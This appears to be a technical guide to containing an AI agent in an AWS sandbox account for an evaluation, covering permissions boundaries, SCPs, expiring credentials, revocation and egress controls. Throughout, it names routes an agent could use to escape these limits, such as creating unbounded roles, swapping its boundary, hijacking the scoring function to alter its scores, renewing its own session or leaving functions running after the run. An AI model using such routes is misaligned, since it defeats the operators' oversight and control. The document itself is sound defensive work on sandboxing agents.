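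This task requires the agent to read settings in Oregon but not to build anything there. The operator could add `ec2:Describe*` to the exemptions, which would let the agent examine machines in every region while still letting it start them only in Virginia. AWS publishes a similar permissions policy that lets a user view machines everywhere but change them only in three European regions. If the agent had to build a second copy of the application in Oregon, the operator would have to permit both regions fully, which would double the total default quota for standard machines from 5 vCPUs to 10.

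The default SCPs of AWS's sandbox product were too strict for some of the UK operators' planned exercises. They blocked the Textract operations that process documents in the background, so the operators allowed those individually. The operators also needed Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, to send requests across regions, so their region rule exempts Bedrock entirely. This makes a paid service available in every region, and the operators limit the cost by denying Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and setting a daily budget of 50 dollars.

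An evaluator can find most such conflicts before the run by running a known correct solution under the agent's role and SCPs. If AWS denies a step, the evaluator can loosen the limit that blocked it, change the task or exclude the task from the score.

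## Permissions boundaries

The limits on regions, services and purchases are in SCPs, so they apply to every role in the agent's account. A limit on the agent's role alone is much weaker, because an agent that can create roles can create one without the limit.

Suppose the operator adds a small Lambda function to the otherwise empty account to score the agent's work and save the scores in a storage bucket. The function's role needs write access to the bucket, but the agent's role should not have it, so the operator adds a Deny for the bucket to the agent's permissions policy. An agent with an administrator-like role could delete that Deny, or create a second role with full permissions and use it to change its scores.

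The operator could forbid the agent from creating roles, but functions and virtual machines often need their own roles. Somebody would then have to be on call for all six hours to create them by hand. Central teams that created roles for human developers became a bottleneck, according to AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries*.

### How a boundary caps a role

A permissions boundary is a policy attached to one user or role that limits the permissions that user or role can get from its other policies. It has the same format as other policies but grants no permissions. In the set notation used for SCPs, a role with its own policies I and boundary B has at most the permissions in I ∩ B.

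AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user named Shirley, whose boundary allows all actions on storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her only policy allows her to create IAM users. She cannot create them, because her boundary does not include IAM, and she cannot start a virtual machine, because no policy grants her that. The boundary and the policy have no actions in common, so she cannot do anything.

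Each user or role can have only one boundary, of up to 6,144 characters.

### The delegation pattern

AWS introduced permissions boundaries so that administrators could safely let other people create roles. AWS's *Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries* explains that without one, a developer who could manage an application's role might attach an administrator policy to it and gain full access to the account. In this delegation pattern, the developer (or agent) may create a role only if it has a boundary the administrator chose.

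The following policy adapts a sample from AWS's *Secure CDK deployments with IAM permission boundaries*. It is the boundary for the agent's role and for every role the agent creates:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "AllowByDefault",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "RolesNeedThisBoundary",
      "Effect": "Deny",
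      "Action": [
        "iam:CreateRole",
        "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary",
        "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePolicy"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "iam:PermissionsBoundary":
            "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/agent-boundary"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoRemovalAndNoUsers",
      "Effect": "Deny",
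      "Action": [
        "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary",
        "iam:DeleteUserPermissionsBoundary",
        "iam:CreateUser",
        "iam:CreateAccessKey"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoBoundaryEdits",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:CreatePolicyVersion",
        "iam:DeletePolicy",
        "iam:DeletePolicyVersion",
        "iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion"
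      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/agent-boundary"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OperatorResourcesOffLimits",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:iam::*:role/operator-*",
        "arn:aws:lambda:*:*:function:operator-*",
        "arn:aws:s3:::operator-*"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy is named agent-boundary, so its second statement refers to the policy itself. If the agent tries to create a role with a different boundary, or with none, the condition is true and AWS denies the request. The same condition stops the agent from adding permissions to an existing role that lacks the boundary.

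AWS's shorter sample for human developers puts these requirements in the developer's permissions policy. An agent that can edit its own permissions policy could delete them, so they are safer in the boundary.

### The containment argument

The case for this pattern is a proof by induction. Call an identity bounded if it carries agent-boundary. The proof needs four premises:

- The agent's own role is bounded.
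- A bounded identity can create only bounded identities.
- A bounded identity cannot edit the boundary, or remove or replace it on any identity.
- A bounded identity cannot act through an unbounded one that already exists.

Suppose that every identity the agent has reached in n steps is bounded. If its next step is to create an identity, the new one is bounded too. If it moves to an existing identity instead, that one must also be bounded, and all the earlier ones remain so. The agent starts from a bounded role, so every identity it ever reaches is bounded. If the policies of these identities allow the sets I₀, I₁, I₂ and so on, then the agent's total permissions from them are

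**(I₀ ∩ B) ∪ (I₁ ∩ B) ∪ (I₂ ∩ B) ∪ … = (I₀ ∪ I₁ ∪ I₂ ∪ …) ∩ B**

The right-hand side is never larger than B, so the agent cannot get past the boundary by creating more roles.

The result is weaker if new roles carry a different boundary from the agent's. In AWS's longest example, an administrator named María lets a colleague, Zhang, create users. Zhang's boundary does not include storage, but the boundary for the users he creates does. AWS notes that María is in effect trusting Zhang with storage, since he can create a user who has access to it. His total reach is the union of the two boundaries. One advantage of María's arrangement is that the new users cannot manage IAM, so they cannot create more users themselves. The agent's roles may create further roles indefinitely, which the operator may find harder to clean up.

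The proof establishes a limit on which requests the agent's identities can make, but not on how many they can make or for how long. For example, a scheduled function with a bounded role can keep starting permitted machines after the sixth hour. AWS uses boundaries in a similar situation, when a customer lets an outside software company set up its product in the customer's account. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, one set of limits applies to the company's temporary session, and a permissions boundary applies to the roles created or managed through that session.

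### Testing the premises about new roles and edits

The operator can make sure of the first premise by checking the agent's role before handing over the credentials.

AWS tested a permissions boundary that blocked AWS Config, a recording service. The test used the Cloud Development Kit (CDK), a tool that turns program code into cloud resources. AWS first tried to deploy a function that would create a Config rule, along with a new role that had no boundary, and IAM refused to create the role. When AWS added the boundary, IAM created the role and the function ran, but AWS denied the function's request to create the Config rule. An operator can run the same kind of test in a few minutes. The error message identifies an explicit deny in a permissions boundary, so the operator won't mistake an unrelated refusal for a successful test.

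Service-linked roles, whose permissions AWS defines, are an exception because nobody can set a boundary on them, according to AWS's *PutRolePermissionsBoundary*. Creating an account's first Auto Scaling group also creates a service-linked role, and AWS says that a user who does not name the role needs no permission to pass it. The agent can therefore create a role without a boundary, and may be able to use the service to do things the agent's boundary forbids. As with SCPs, the remedy is to deny the requests that trigger the service's actions.

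Most mistakes with the third premise come from overlooking a way to change a boundary. IAM keeps several versions of a policy and enforces the default one, so anyone who can change the default can loosen the cap on every role that carries it. Replacing a boundary gets around it as effectively as deleting it. The sample policy for development teams in AWS's *Controlling Builder Team Access to Development Environments* denies deletion but lets builders set any boundary on most roles, so a builder could swap the required boundary for a looser one. AWS offers the sample only as a starting point and tells customers to understand it in detail before using it. Deleting a whole role is harmless by comparison, because a new role with the same name needs the boundary again.

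### Roles that existed before the run

The fourth premise is the hardest to guarantee because it depends on everything else in the account. The agent could take on an unbounded role directly if the role's trust policy allows it. It could also pass the role to a service, which means configuring the service so that it can later act with the role's permissions. New virtual machines and functions get their roles this way.

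AWS gives the example of Alice, who has no access to storage. If she can pass a suitable service a role that has storage access, the service can read or change the stored files on her behalf. She needs the `iam:PassRole` permission to do this, and AWS advises against granting it for all roles because of the risk of unintended privilege escalation.

An operator can use role names to limit which roles the agent may pass, and the condition key `iam:PassedToService` to limit which services may receive them. AWS warns that tags on the role do not reliably control this. In the boundary above, the last statement stops the agent from passing or assuming any role whose name begins with "operator-". The SCP that protects those roles from changes does not restrict passing them. A stricter version of the statement would let the agent pass only roles whose names begin with "agent-", which would also stop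 it from passing an unbounded role that the operator had forgotten.

CloudTrail does not log a separate event when the agent passes a role, because `iam:PassRole` is a permission, not a request. To find out which roles the agent passed, the operator has to read the records of the requests that created or changed resources, such as the CreateFunction record for a function.

**Roles that services already hold.** For most services, AWS checks the permission to pass a role only once, at setup. The scoring function already has its role, so an agent that could replace the function's code would get that role's permissions without needing permission to pass it. An intruder used an over-privileged function this way in an AWS account in November 2025. The last statement of the boundary therefore covers the function as well as its role. Running the scoring function in another account is simplest and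 removes the problem. An agent that can log in to a virtual machine can likewise use the permissions of that machine's role.

Before anyone can use the CDK in an account, they have to bootstrap it, a setup step that creates five roles, according to AWS (2026). CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds resources from templates, uses one of these roles for deployments. By default, this role has full administrator permissions, which CloudFormation uses instead of the permissions of the person or agent who requested the deployment. AWS describes a second role, which starts deployments, as "effectively an administrator".

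A permissions boundary has to be on the CDK's deployment role to prevent privilege escalation through the CDK. A user on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, received this explanation after a boundary had not prevented it. Since version 2.54.0, the CDK's bootstrap command has had an option that attaches a boundary to that role. The role can keep its administrator policy, because the boundary limits what it can do. If the agent bootstraps the account itself during the run, the boundary on its own role forces it to use that option. But if somebody bootstrapped the account earlier, perhaps for a previous evaluation, the deployment role may not have a boundary.

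**Existing users.** María's policy lets Zhang reset passwords and create access keys for every user except those it lists, and it lists only her. If the account had a second administrator, Zhang could create keys for that person and sign requests as them. The agent's boundary avoids this by denying access key creation for all users. AWS's development-team sample also leaves out user creation, because people sign in through a central service and functions use roles.

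A new account has few roles to check, and the operator can list them all before the run. A reused account needs more care because roles that people made while fixing something probably don't carry the boundary, although roles left over from earlier bounded agents do.

### Grants through resource policies

Even if all four premises hold, there is still the exception for resource policies, which can sometimes grant an action that a boundary merely omits. Within one account, the effect depends on how the resource's policy identifies the recipient:

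| The resource's policy grants access to | Does an omission from the boundary block it? |
|---|---|
| A role | Yes |
| One particular session of a role | No |
| An IAM user | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that specifies the role | No |

An explicit Deny in the boundary blocks all four. AWS illustrates this with Nikhil, a user Zhang created. Nikhil's boundary denies access to a bucket of logs, so he can't open it even if the bucket's policy allows it. The boundary neither allows nor denies access to Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys, so Nikhil can read a secret if the policy on that secret lets him.

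The exception matters because an agent can write policies for many of the resources it creates. A boundary that only lists permitted actions is therefore less secure than it looks, and a list of permitted services is safer in an SCP than in a boundary. The agent's boundary allows everything and explicitly denies specific actions, so the exception cannot undo its limits.

A permissions boundary can also block access that the operator meant to allow. Some resource policies use the NotPrincipal element to deny access to everyone except a named list. AWS warns that such a statement always denies a role or user with a permissions boundary, even one on the list. If an operator shared task files with the agent this way, the agent could not open them, and the operator could mistake this for a failure by the agent. AWS recommends a condition on the principal's name instead of NotPrincipal.

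### Boundaries or SCPs

| | Permissions boundary | SCP |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Each user or role that carries it | Every user and role in the account, including the root user |
| Who can change it | Anyone in the account with the necessary IAM permissions | Identities with the necessary permissions in the management account |
| Space | One policy of 6,144 characters | Ten policies of 10,240 characters at each level |
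| What it misses | Identities without it, service-linked roles, some grants through resource policies | The management account, service-linked roles, a few exempt tasks |

An SCP covers new roles automatically, so it doesn't need the induction argument. AWS recommends using SCPs to restrict developers and permissions boundaries to restrict the roles they create, partly because a developer's permissions can be too varied to fit in one boundary. For the same reason, SCPs are a better choice for the agent's region, service and purchase limits.

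If the agent's account is empty except for the agent's role and an operator role that nobody inside the account can assume, an SCP can do nearly everything a boundary can. The operator needs both when identities in the same account should have different limits, as with the scoring function or two agents with different tasks. An SCP can exempt particular roles, but the operator then has to keep the agent from gaining access to each exempt role. An evaluator without access to the management account may have to rely on a boundary alone. Any unbounded administrator in the account can then remove the boundary, so the fourth premise becomes even more important.

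When the operator uses both an SCP and a permissions boundary, the SCP should protect the boundary. DCE's *Policies and Permissions* gives an example from Disposable Cloud Environment (DCE), an open-source tool that lends out temporary AWS accounts. The tool's SCP prevents everyone except one administrator role from changing the roles and policies the tool depends on. For the agent with six hours, the operator can copy the second, third and fourth statements of agent-boundary into an SCP and exempt only operator-admin. If the agent then got control of the scoring function, it could change its scores but still could not use the function's role to create an unbounded role or rewrite the boundary.

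## Short-lived credentials

SCPs and permissions boundaries limit which requests an agent can make, but not how long it can keep making them. Operators limit the time by giving the agent credentials that expire. A leaked credential then stops working within minutes or hours, and the agent loses access at the end of the run.

### How STS issues a credential

For the agent with six hours, the operator creates a role called operator-agent. Its trust policy lets only the test harness, the program that runs the evaluation, assume it. The harness works from another account, and according to AWS's *AssumeRole*, such a caller also needs its own account's permission to assume the role.

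The harness sends this request to STS:

```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/operator-agent \
  --role-session-name run-0417 \
  --duration-seconds 3600 \
  --policy file://session-policy.json \
  --tags Key=AccessType,Value=AI \
  --source-identity run-0417
```

STS returns an access key ID, a secret access key, a session token and an expiry time. The harness copies them into the agent's container. The agent's tools then sign each request with the secret key and include the session token.

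A credential of this kind lasts one hour by default and at least 15 minutes. The operator sets a maximum of 1 to 12 hours for each role, and STS rejects a request for longer instead of issuing a shorter credential. If the harness uses one role to take on another, which AWS calls role chaining, the limit is one hour whatever the role's maximum. A harness should work under a role, because the alternative is usually a long-term key stored on its computer. The one-hour limit therefore applies, and the harness has to renew its credential during the six hours.

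AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that a user can request new credentials before the old ones expire, as long as the user still has permission to do so. The harness can request them a few minutes before they expire, so the agent keeps working without interruption.

The agent should not be able to renew its own access. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a session can assume its own role again if the trust policy lists that role or the whole account, so an agent with such a role could stay in the account indefinitely. Naming the role operator-agent helps because the SCP that protects roles beginning with "operator-" stops the agent from editing the trust policy, and the permissions boundary, agent-boundary, stops it from assuming any role with that prefix. The operator must then make sure no policy exempts the whole prefix.

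STS can also issue credentials that last up to 36 hours, through the GetSessionToken and GetFederationToken operations. A session created with AssumeRole cannot call either operation.

### A session policy for one run

The harness can send a session policy with its request. This one narrows the role's permissions for run 0417:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "AllowByDefault",
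      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "BucketsOfThisRunOnly",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "NotResource": "arn:aws:s3:::run-0417-*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoOtherRoles",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

Without the first statement, the session could do nothing. The second keeps the agent away from storage buckets whose names don't begin with the run's number, such as leftovers from an earlier run. The third stops the agent from exchanging this session for one without the policy. A task that uses the Cloud Development Kit would need exceptions to both Deny statements, because the kit uses its own bucket and roles.

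The operator could write the same rules into the role, but would have to edit the role before every run and wait for the change to take effect. A session policy applies as soon as the session begins, according to AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale*. The harness can also send a different policy at each renewal. For example, in the last half hour of a run, it could block the agent from starting new machines, so there would be less to clean up.

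Session policies have a lower size limit than other policies. The harness can include one policy in the request, refer to up to 10 stored policies, or do both, but the total can't exceed 2,048 characters. AWS also compresses the policies and tags into a format with a separate limit, so a request can fail even when the text is short enough.

A more serious weakness is that the policy covers only the agent's own session. If the agent creates a function with a new role, the function can open any bucket that role allows and can assume other roles. The operator should therefore put the ban on AssumeRole in agent-boundary too. Functions and virtual machines would still get their roles, because AWS services assume those roles for them.

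### Session tags and source identity

Session tags are labels that policies can test, and a session can have up to 50. In its guidance on agents, AWS suggests tagging agent sessions with AccessType=AI. A policy can then let people delete stored files while refusing the same request from an agent with the same role. The harness can mark a tag as transitive, which carries it into any role the agent takes on from that session. The agent cannot overwrite an inherited tag, because STS refuses the request.

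A source identity is a name that carries over from one role to the next. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* notes that nobody can change it once it is set, whereas the session name can change each time one role assumes another. The trust policy can require the harness to supply a source identity, such as run-0417. After the run, the operator can search CloudTrail for that name and find what the agent did under any role it assumed directly.

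The search would miss the agent's functions and machines, because AWS assumes their roles without copying the agent's tags or source identity. The operator has to trace these roles to the agent using the records of who created them.

AWS has started to identify agents itself. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports the launch of AWS IAM for Agents, which gives each agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview feature that lets policies and CloudTrail distinguish between agents working under the same role. The preview supports only two AWS hosting services, so an evaluator who runs the agent in a container on their own computer still needs tags and source identity to identify it.

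### Six hours with one-hour credentials

Suppose the run lasts from 09:00 to 15:00 and the harness renews five minutes before each expiry:

| Time | Event | How long the access or resource lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The harness gets the first credential | Until 10:00 |
| 09:20 | The agent starts a virtual machine with its own role | Until somebody deletes it |
| 09:55, 10:50, 11:45, 12:40, 13:35 | The harness gets a new one-hour credential | One hour each |
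| 11:10 | The agent creates a function that runs every hour | Until somebody deletes it |
| 12:10 | The agent publishes its current credential in a log by mistake | Until 12:45 |
| 14:30 | The harness gets the last credential, for 1,800 seconds | Until 15:00 |

Expiry works well against the leak at 12:10. Whoever finds the credential has at most 35 minutes to use it, compared with 2 hours and 50 minutes if the harness had issued one credential for the whole run. The last renewal is easy to get wrong. If the harness requested the usual one-hour credential at 14:30, the agent would have access until 15:30, which is 30 minutes after the run ends.

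At 15:00 AWS starts rejecting the agent's requests, but the virtual machine keeps running and adding to the bill. AWS gives the machine credentials for its role and replaces them automatically, and the role's maximum session length does not apply to them. A program the agent left on the machine can therefore keep sending requests. The function also starts again every hour with new credentials.

Identities the agent created during the run outlast its credentials as well. An access key for a new user would work until somebody revoked it, which is one reason agent-boundary denies creating users and keys. The agent can still create roles and write their trust policies. Unless an RCP prevents it, a trust policy can admit an outside account, whose owner could use the role long after the run. AWS sets the length of a web console session separately, at up to 12 hours, so the session may outlast the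 credential that opened it.

An operator can give all these identities the same deadline. AWS policies can test the current time, so the operator can attach an SCP before the run that denies every action after 15:00 to every role except operator-admin:

```json
{
  "Sid": "EndOfRun",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateGreaterThan": {
      "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-15T15:00:00Z"
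    },
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/operator-admin"
    }
  }
}
```

AWS would then refuse requests from the machine and the function as well as the agent. The statement does not shut the machine down or block its internet traffic, and like other SCPs it does not restrict service-linked roles. It is still worth having because it covers roles the operator doesn't know about.

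### Revoking access early

If the harness stops renewing credentials at 13:00, the agent can still use the one issued at 12:40 until 13:40. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke a credential once STS has issued it. However, AWS checks the credential's permissions at every request, so the operator can stop the agent sooner by removing those permissions.

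According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the "Revoke active sessions" button in the IAM console attaches a policy to the role that denies everything to sessions that began before a certain time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds ahead to catch sessions that begin while the policy is still propagating. Later sessions are unaffected, so the operator has to stop the harness before pressing the button, or the next renewal will restore the agent's access.

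An explicit Deny is also safer than deleting the role's permissions, because a bucket's own policy might still admit the role.

IAM immediately records a Deny policy that revokes an agent's credentials, but the systems that check requests receive it later. AWS's documentation gives the delay as several seconds or longer in one place and possibly a few minutes in another. AWS also warns that an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds, so an agent that is already deleting files could finish before the Deny takes effect. Revocation can shorten an incident, but the operator should set any limit that must hold throughout a run before the run starts.

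Revoking sessions is less useful against the agent's virtual machine, because AWS would soon give the machine new credentials issued after the cutoff. The operator needs to attach a Deny without a time condition to the machine's role, or apply an emergency SCP that denies everything to all roles except operator-admin. AWS also describes using SCPs to revoke the sessions of specific users. A similar SCP that denies requests with the source identity run-0417 would stop the agent without affecting other work in the account, but it would not block the machine or the function.

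### Removing the root user's credentials

The root user's password and access keys do not expire, so an agent that found them could use them after its own credentials had expired. Nobody in the account can attach a restrictive policy to the root user.

The best protection is to have no root credentials. An organization can switch on central management of root credentials, as described in an AWS guide. New accounts in the organization then have no root password, and nobody can get one through password recovery. In older accounts, the operator has to delete any existing root credentials. AWS's sample script for this removes only the password, so an operator reusing a sandbox account should extend it to delete access keys, following AWS's instructions.

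A few jobs used to require the root password, such as removing a bucket policy that an agent had set by mistake and that denied access to everyone, including the operator. An administrator can now remove that policy through a root session, which lasts at most 15 minutes and permits only one kind of task. Only the management account, or a member account to which it has delegated the job, can start one. The management account's own root user must keep its credentials, so these need protection outside AWS, away from the computer where the agent runs.

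### Giving the agent a credential or a signing proxy

The harness in the timeline puts each credential in the agent's container. Ordinary AWS tools then work without changes, but the agent can read the credential and copy it elsewhere. The container should hold no other credentials. *agent-aws*, an open-source tool for running coding agents with read-only AWS access, puts short-lived credentials in a temporary directory for each run and hides the developer's AWS folder, which can contain a sign-in token that would let the agent obtain administrator credentials.

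Alternatively, the operator can keep the credential in a proxy, a program outside the container through which all the agent's requests pass. Cloudflare offers this in its sandboxes for agents. In its example, the agent sends a request to a company's code server without an access token, and the proxy adds the token on the way. AWS requests need more than an added token because the sender has to compute a signature from the secret key and the content of the request. The proxy must therefore check, sign and forward each request.

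With a signing proxy, the agent has no credential to leak, and the operator can cut off its access at once by stopping the proxy, without waiting for a policy change to take effect. The proxy can also enforce rules that IAM can't, such as a maximum number of machines per run. However, it has to run where the agent can't read its files. AWS's local proxy for its MCP Server does not ensure this, because it uses a credential profile on the developer's machine.

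The agent can also obtain credentials through the proxy, because a successful AssumeRole request returns a new credential in the response. The proxy or the boundary has to block these requests. An agent that can log in to its virtual machine can also read the credentials of the machine's role and use them to send requests without going through the proxy. The operator could restrict those credentials to a particular network, or forbid machines with roles if the task permits.

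AWS has applied a similar idea to other companies' services. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that AWS released a preview of IAM Credential Broker on November 29, 2026. The service stores the original credential for an outside system, such as Snowflake or Microsoft Azure. If that system uses the OAuth sign-in standard, the agent receives only short-lived tokens, which the service renews in the background after a user has approved access once. Automatic renewal is convenient for long tasks, but it could also keep an agent connected after its run, and an agent in a sandbox account doesn't need such connections.

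One-hour credentials in the container are a reasonable choice for the example agent. The agent needs to create machines and functions with roles, so a proxy would keep only some of the account's credentials from it. A proxy is more useful for an agent like Classmethod's, which only had to read an account's state and could have done so without holding a credential.

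## Restricting outbound network and data transfer

Controls on egress, meaning traffic or data leaving the environment the agent is meant to stay in, have to work before anything goes out. If the example agent sends a file to a stranger at 10:00, letting its credentials expire at 15:00 won't get the file back. Egress controls also do the most to protect third parties, because a machine in the sandbox account can only attack what it can reach.

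Data can leave in three ways:

- The agent sends it from the container in which it runs.
- The agent sends it from a machine or function that it started in the account.
- The agent asks AWS to copy the data to another account or share it with one. The file then moves inside AWS and never crosses the operator's network, so no firewall can stop it.

### The container in which the agent runs

The agent's container needs very few network connections. If the harness calls the language model from outside the container, only the agent's AWS requests have to leave the container. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar setup, in which Anthropic hosts the model and the agent's loop, and the agent's commands run in a small virtual machine whose network access the customer controls.

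The strictest setting is no network access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, runs commands this way by default. This prevents a command from uploading the files it reads, but also from downloading a software library. An agent that works on AWS has to reach AWS, so its operator needs an allow-list of destinations.

Most allow-lists consist of domain names. To connect to `ec2.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`, a program first looks up the name and gets a numerical address. A name-resolution filter answers lookups only for names on the list, but a program that already has an address can skip the lookup. AWS Labs' *agent sandbox*, a design for running untrusted code, therefore adds a second block at the packet level. The name-resolution filter should also refuse to forward lookups for unlisted names, because a lookup can itself carry a little data.

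The allow-list for outbound traffic should contain exact endpoints. An entry such as `*.amazonaws.com` also covers other customers' storage buckets and web interfaces, which have addresses under the same domain. GitLab, which runs a platform for coding agents, warns that every service on an allow-list adds to what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections.

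A sandbox may also fail to start. On GitLab's platform, the agent's job then runs without protection by default, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, administrators can make the job fail instead, which is the better setting for an evaluation. Before each run, an evaluator should try to reach one permitted and one forbidden destination from inside the container, because people have wrongly connected supposedly isolated evaluations to the internet.

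A fixed list treats every message to a permitted destination alike. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), AWS's open-source sandbox of that name can take the agent's earlier actions into account. For example, a rule can block outbound web requests once the agent has read a file from a confidential folder. All the agent's traffic leaves through one gateway, which can also sign its AWS requests. The tool is a developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon. Its record of the agent's actions leaves out files that the operator shares with the agent directly, so confidential files need to go through the tool's own interpreters. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the design relies on more code than simpler sandboxes do, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the rules. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that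 researchers had found a flaw in the network filter of a widely used hosted sandbox that could let agents leak data.

### What Nitro Sandboxes isolate

Ordinary containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw could break out of its container and read the harness's credentials. AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes in November 2026 to strengthen this isolation (AWS *Week in Review*, November 16).

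Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* that each workload gets its own sandbox, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. A workload can be a Kubernetes pod (a small group of containers), a task in AWS's Elastic Container Service (ECS) or another program on an EC2 machine. The sandbox takes its processor time and memory from a parent machine but runs beside it, and AWS's hypervisor, the software that divides up a physical server, keeps the two apart.

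AWS Nitro Sandboxes have two modes for pods and ECS tasks. Isolated mode protects the parent machine and neighboring workloads from a compromised sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the workload from the parent machine's administrators, which is of little use to an evaluator who wants to watch a misbehaving agent. Neither mode costs extra. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists trade-offs including no direct GPU access, at most five sandboxes per vCPU, and half the compute on machines that run two threads per core.

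Nitro Sandboxes don't appear to restrict outbound traffic. In *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, Cross (2026) says that an agent can still make unauthorized calls from inside its sandbox and that customers also need network rules. The article is weak evidence, because Cross also claims that the sandboxes have no external network path. That claim fits Nitro Enclaves, an older feature, since an enclave can communicate only with its parent machine (AWS, *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, 2025). An operator should assume that an agent in a Nitro Sandbox can reach whatever the surrounding network permits, and should test this before a run.

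Operators can set separate network rules for each agent. AWS's *Serverless and Containers* notes that each ECS task can have its own network interface in the customer's private network, so an operator can restrict one task without affecting the others.

### Machines and functions in the account

A new AWS account comes with a private network in each region. This default network has an internet gateway, which connects it to the internet, so a machine the agent starts there can be online within minutes. The operator can delete the default network and create one without a gateway. However, an agent with an administrator-like role can add a gateway and a route to it. It can also edit security groups, the firewall rules attached to each machine. The operator therefore needs a control outside the account to block internet access.

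One option is an SCP that denies creating and attaching internet gateways. Another is VPC Block Public Access, a setting that stops traffic through every internet gateway in a region. (A VPC, or Virtual Private Cloud, is a private network in AWS.) The operator can apply the setting to the whole sandbox unit with a declarative policy. The setting interferes less with infrastructure tasks than the SCP does, because the agent can still create gateways and routes, but no internet traffic passes through them. The policy should also forbid exclusions so that the agent can't exempt its own network.

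Even with every gateway blocked, there are other routes out:

- **Links between networks.** A private network can connect to somebody else's through a peering connection, a VPN or a private endpoint for another customer's service. An SCP should deny the requests that create or accept these links.
- **Functions.** A Lambda function normally runs in a network that AWS manages, with internet access, and its traffic doesn't pass through the account's own gateways or firewalls. An SCP can use the `lambda:VpcIds` condition key to refuse any function that the agent hasn't attached to a private network. Some build and notebook services also have their own internet access, so the operator should check each one before permitting it.
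- **Name lookups.** Machines in a closed network can still look up public names through AWS's resolver. The operator can limit this with Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, which checks lookups against a list of domains.

If a task needs to reach a few outside destinations, the operator can send the machines' traffic through AWS Network Firewall, which can allow web connections to listed domains and block the rest. The firewall relies on the domain name the connecting program provides, so it works better against mistakes than against deliberate evasion.

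The agent must not be able to route traffic around the firewall. The operator can put the network and firewall in a separate account, which should contain nothing else, and share only the subnets (sections of the network) with the sandbox account. The agent can then start machines in those subnets but can't change the routes. An SCP must also stop the agent from creating its own network. This setup suits tasks about applications better than tasks about networks.

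### Transfers through AWS's own interfaces

A machine without a route to the internet can still use AWS through private endpoints, which connect a private network to individual AWS services. An endpoint for a service such as S3 can have a policy that limits who may use it and which resources they may reach, but the default policy allows everything. An agent on a network with no internet gateway can therefore still write to a stranger's bucket through an unrestricted S3 endpoint.

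Endpoint policies don't apply to requests that the agent sends from its container over the internet. For those, the operator can use an SCP with a condition on the account that owns the resource:

```json
{
  "Sid": "WriteToOwnBucketsOnly",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "s3:PutObject*",
    "s3:ReplicateObject"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333"
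    }
  }
}
```

The policy statement blocks writes to S3 buckets outside the sandbox account, including replication, S3's automatic copying of new files to another bucket. It does not block reads, because some AWS services and software installers need to read files from buckets that AWS owns. Queues, databases and other services that accept data need similar statements.

An agent can also leave its files where they are and open their bucket to an outsider. SCPs don't restrict outsiders, so the operator needs a resource control policy (RCP):

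```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OrganizationIdentitiesOnly",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": [
        "s3:*",
        "sqs:*",
        "kms:*",
        "secretsmanager:*",
        "sts:AssumeRole"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
          "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-exampleorg"
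        },
        "BoolIfExists": {
          "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

`Principal` makes the statement apply to everyone, including callers who send no credentials. AWS denies them the listed actions unless they belong to the operator's organization or are an AWS service. Services need the exemption because Lambda, for example, has to assume a role to run a function. Denying the last action on the list stops an outsider from assuming a role whose trust policy the agent has opened to them. Sign-in through an outside identity provider uses different STS actions, and an operator who doesn't need them can deny them too.

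AWS Fundamentals' *SCPs, RCPs, and a kill switch* describes a small organization that uses RCPs in a similar way. Its RCPs block public access to S3, including by callers outside the organization, and require encrypted connections to S3, the SQS message service and Secrets Manager.

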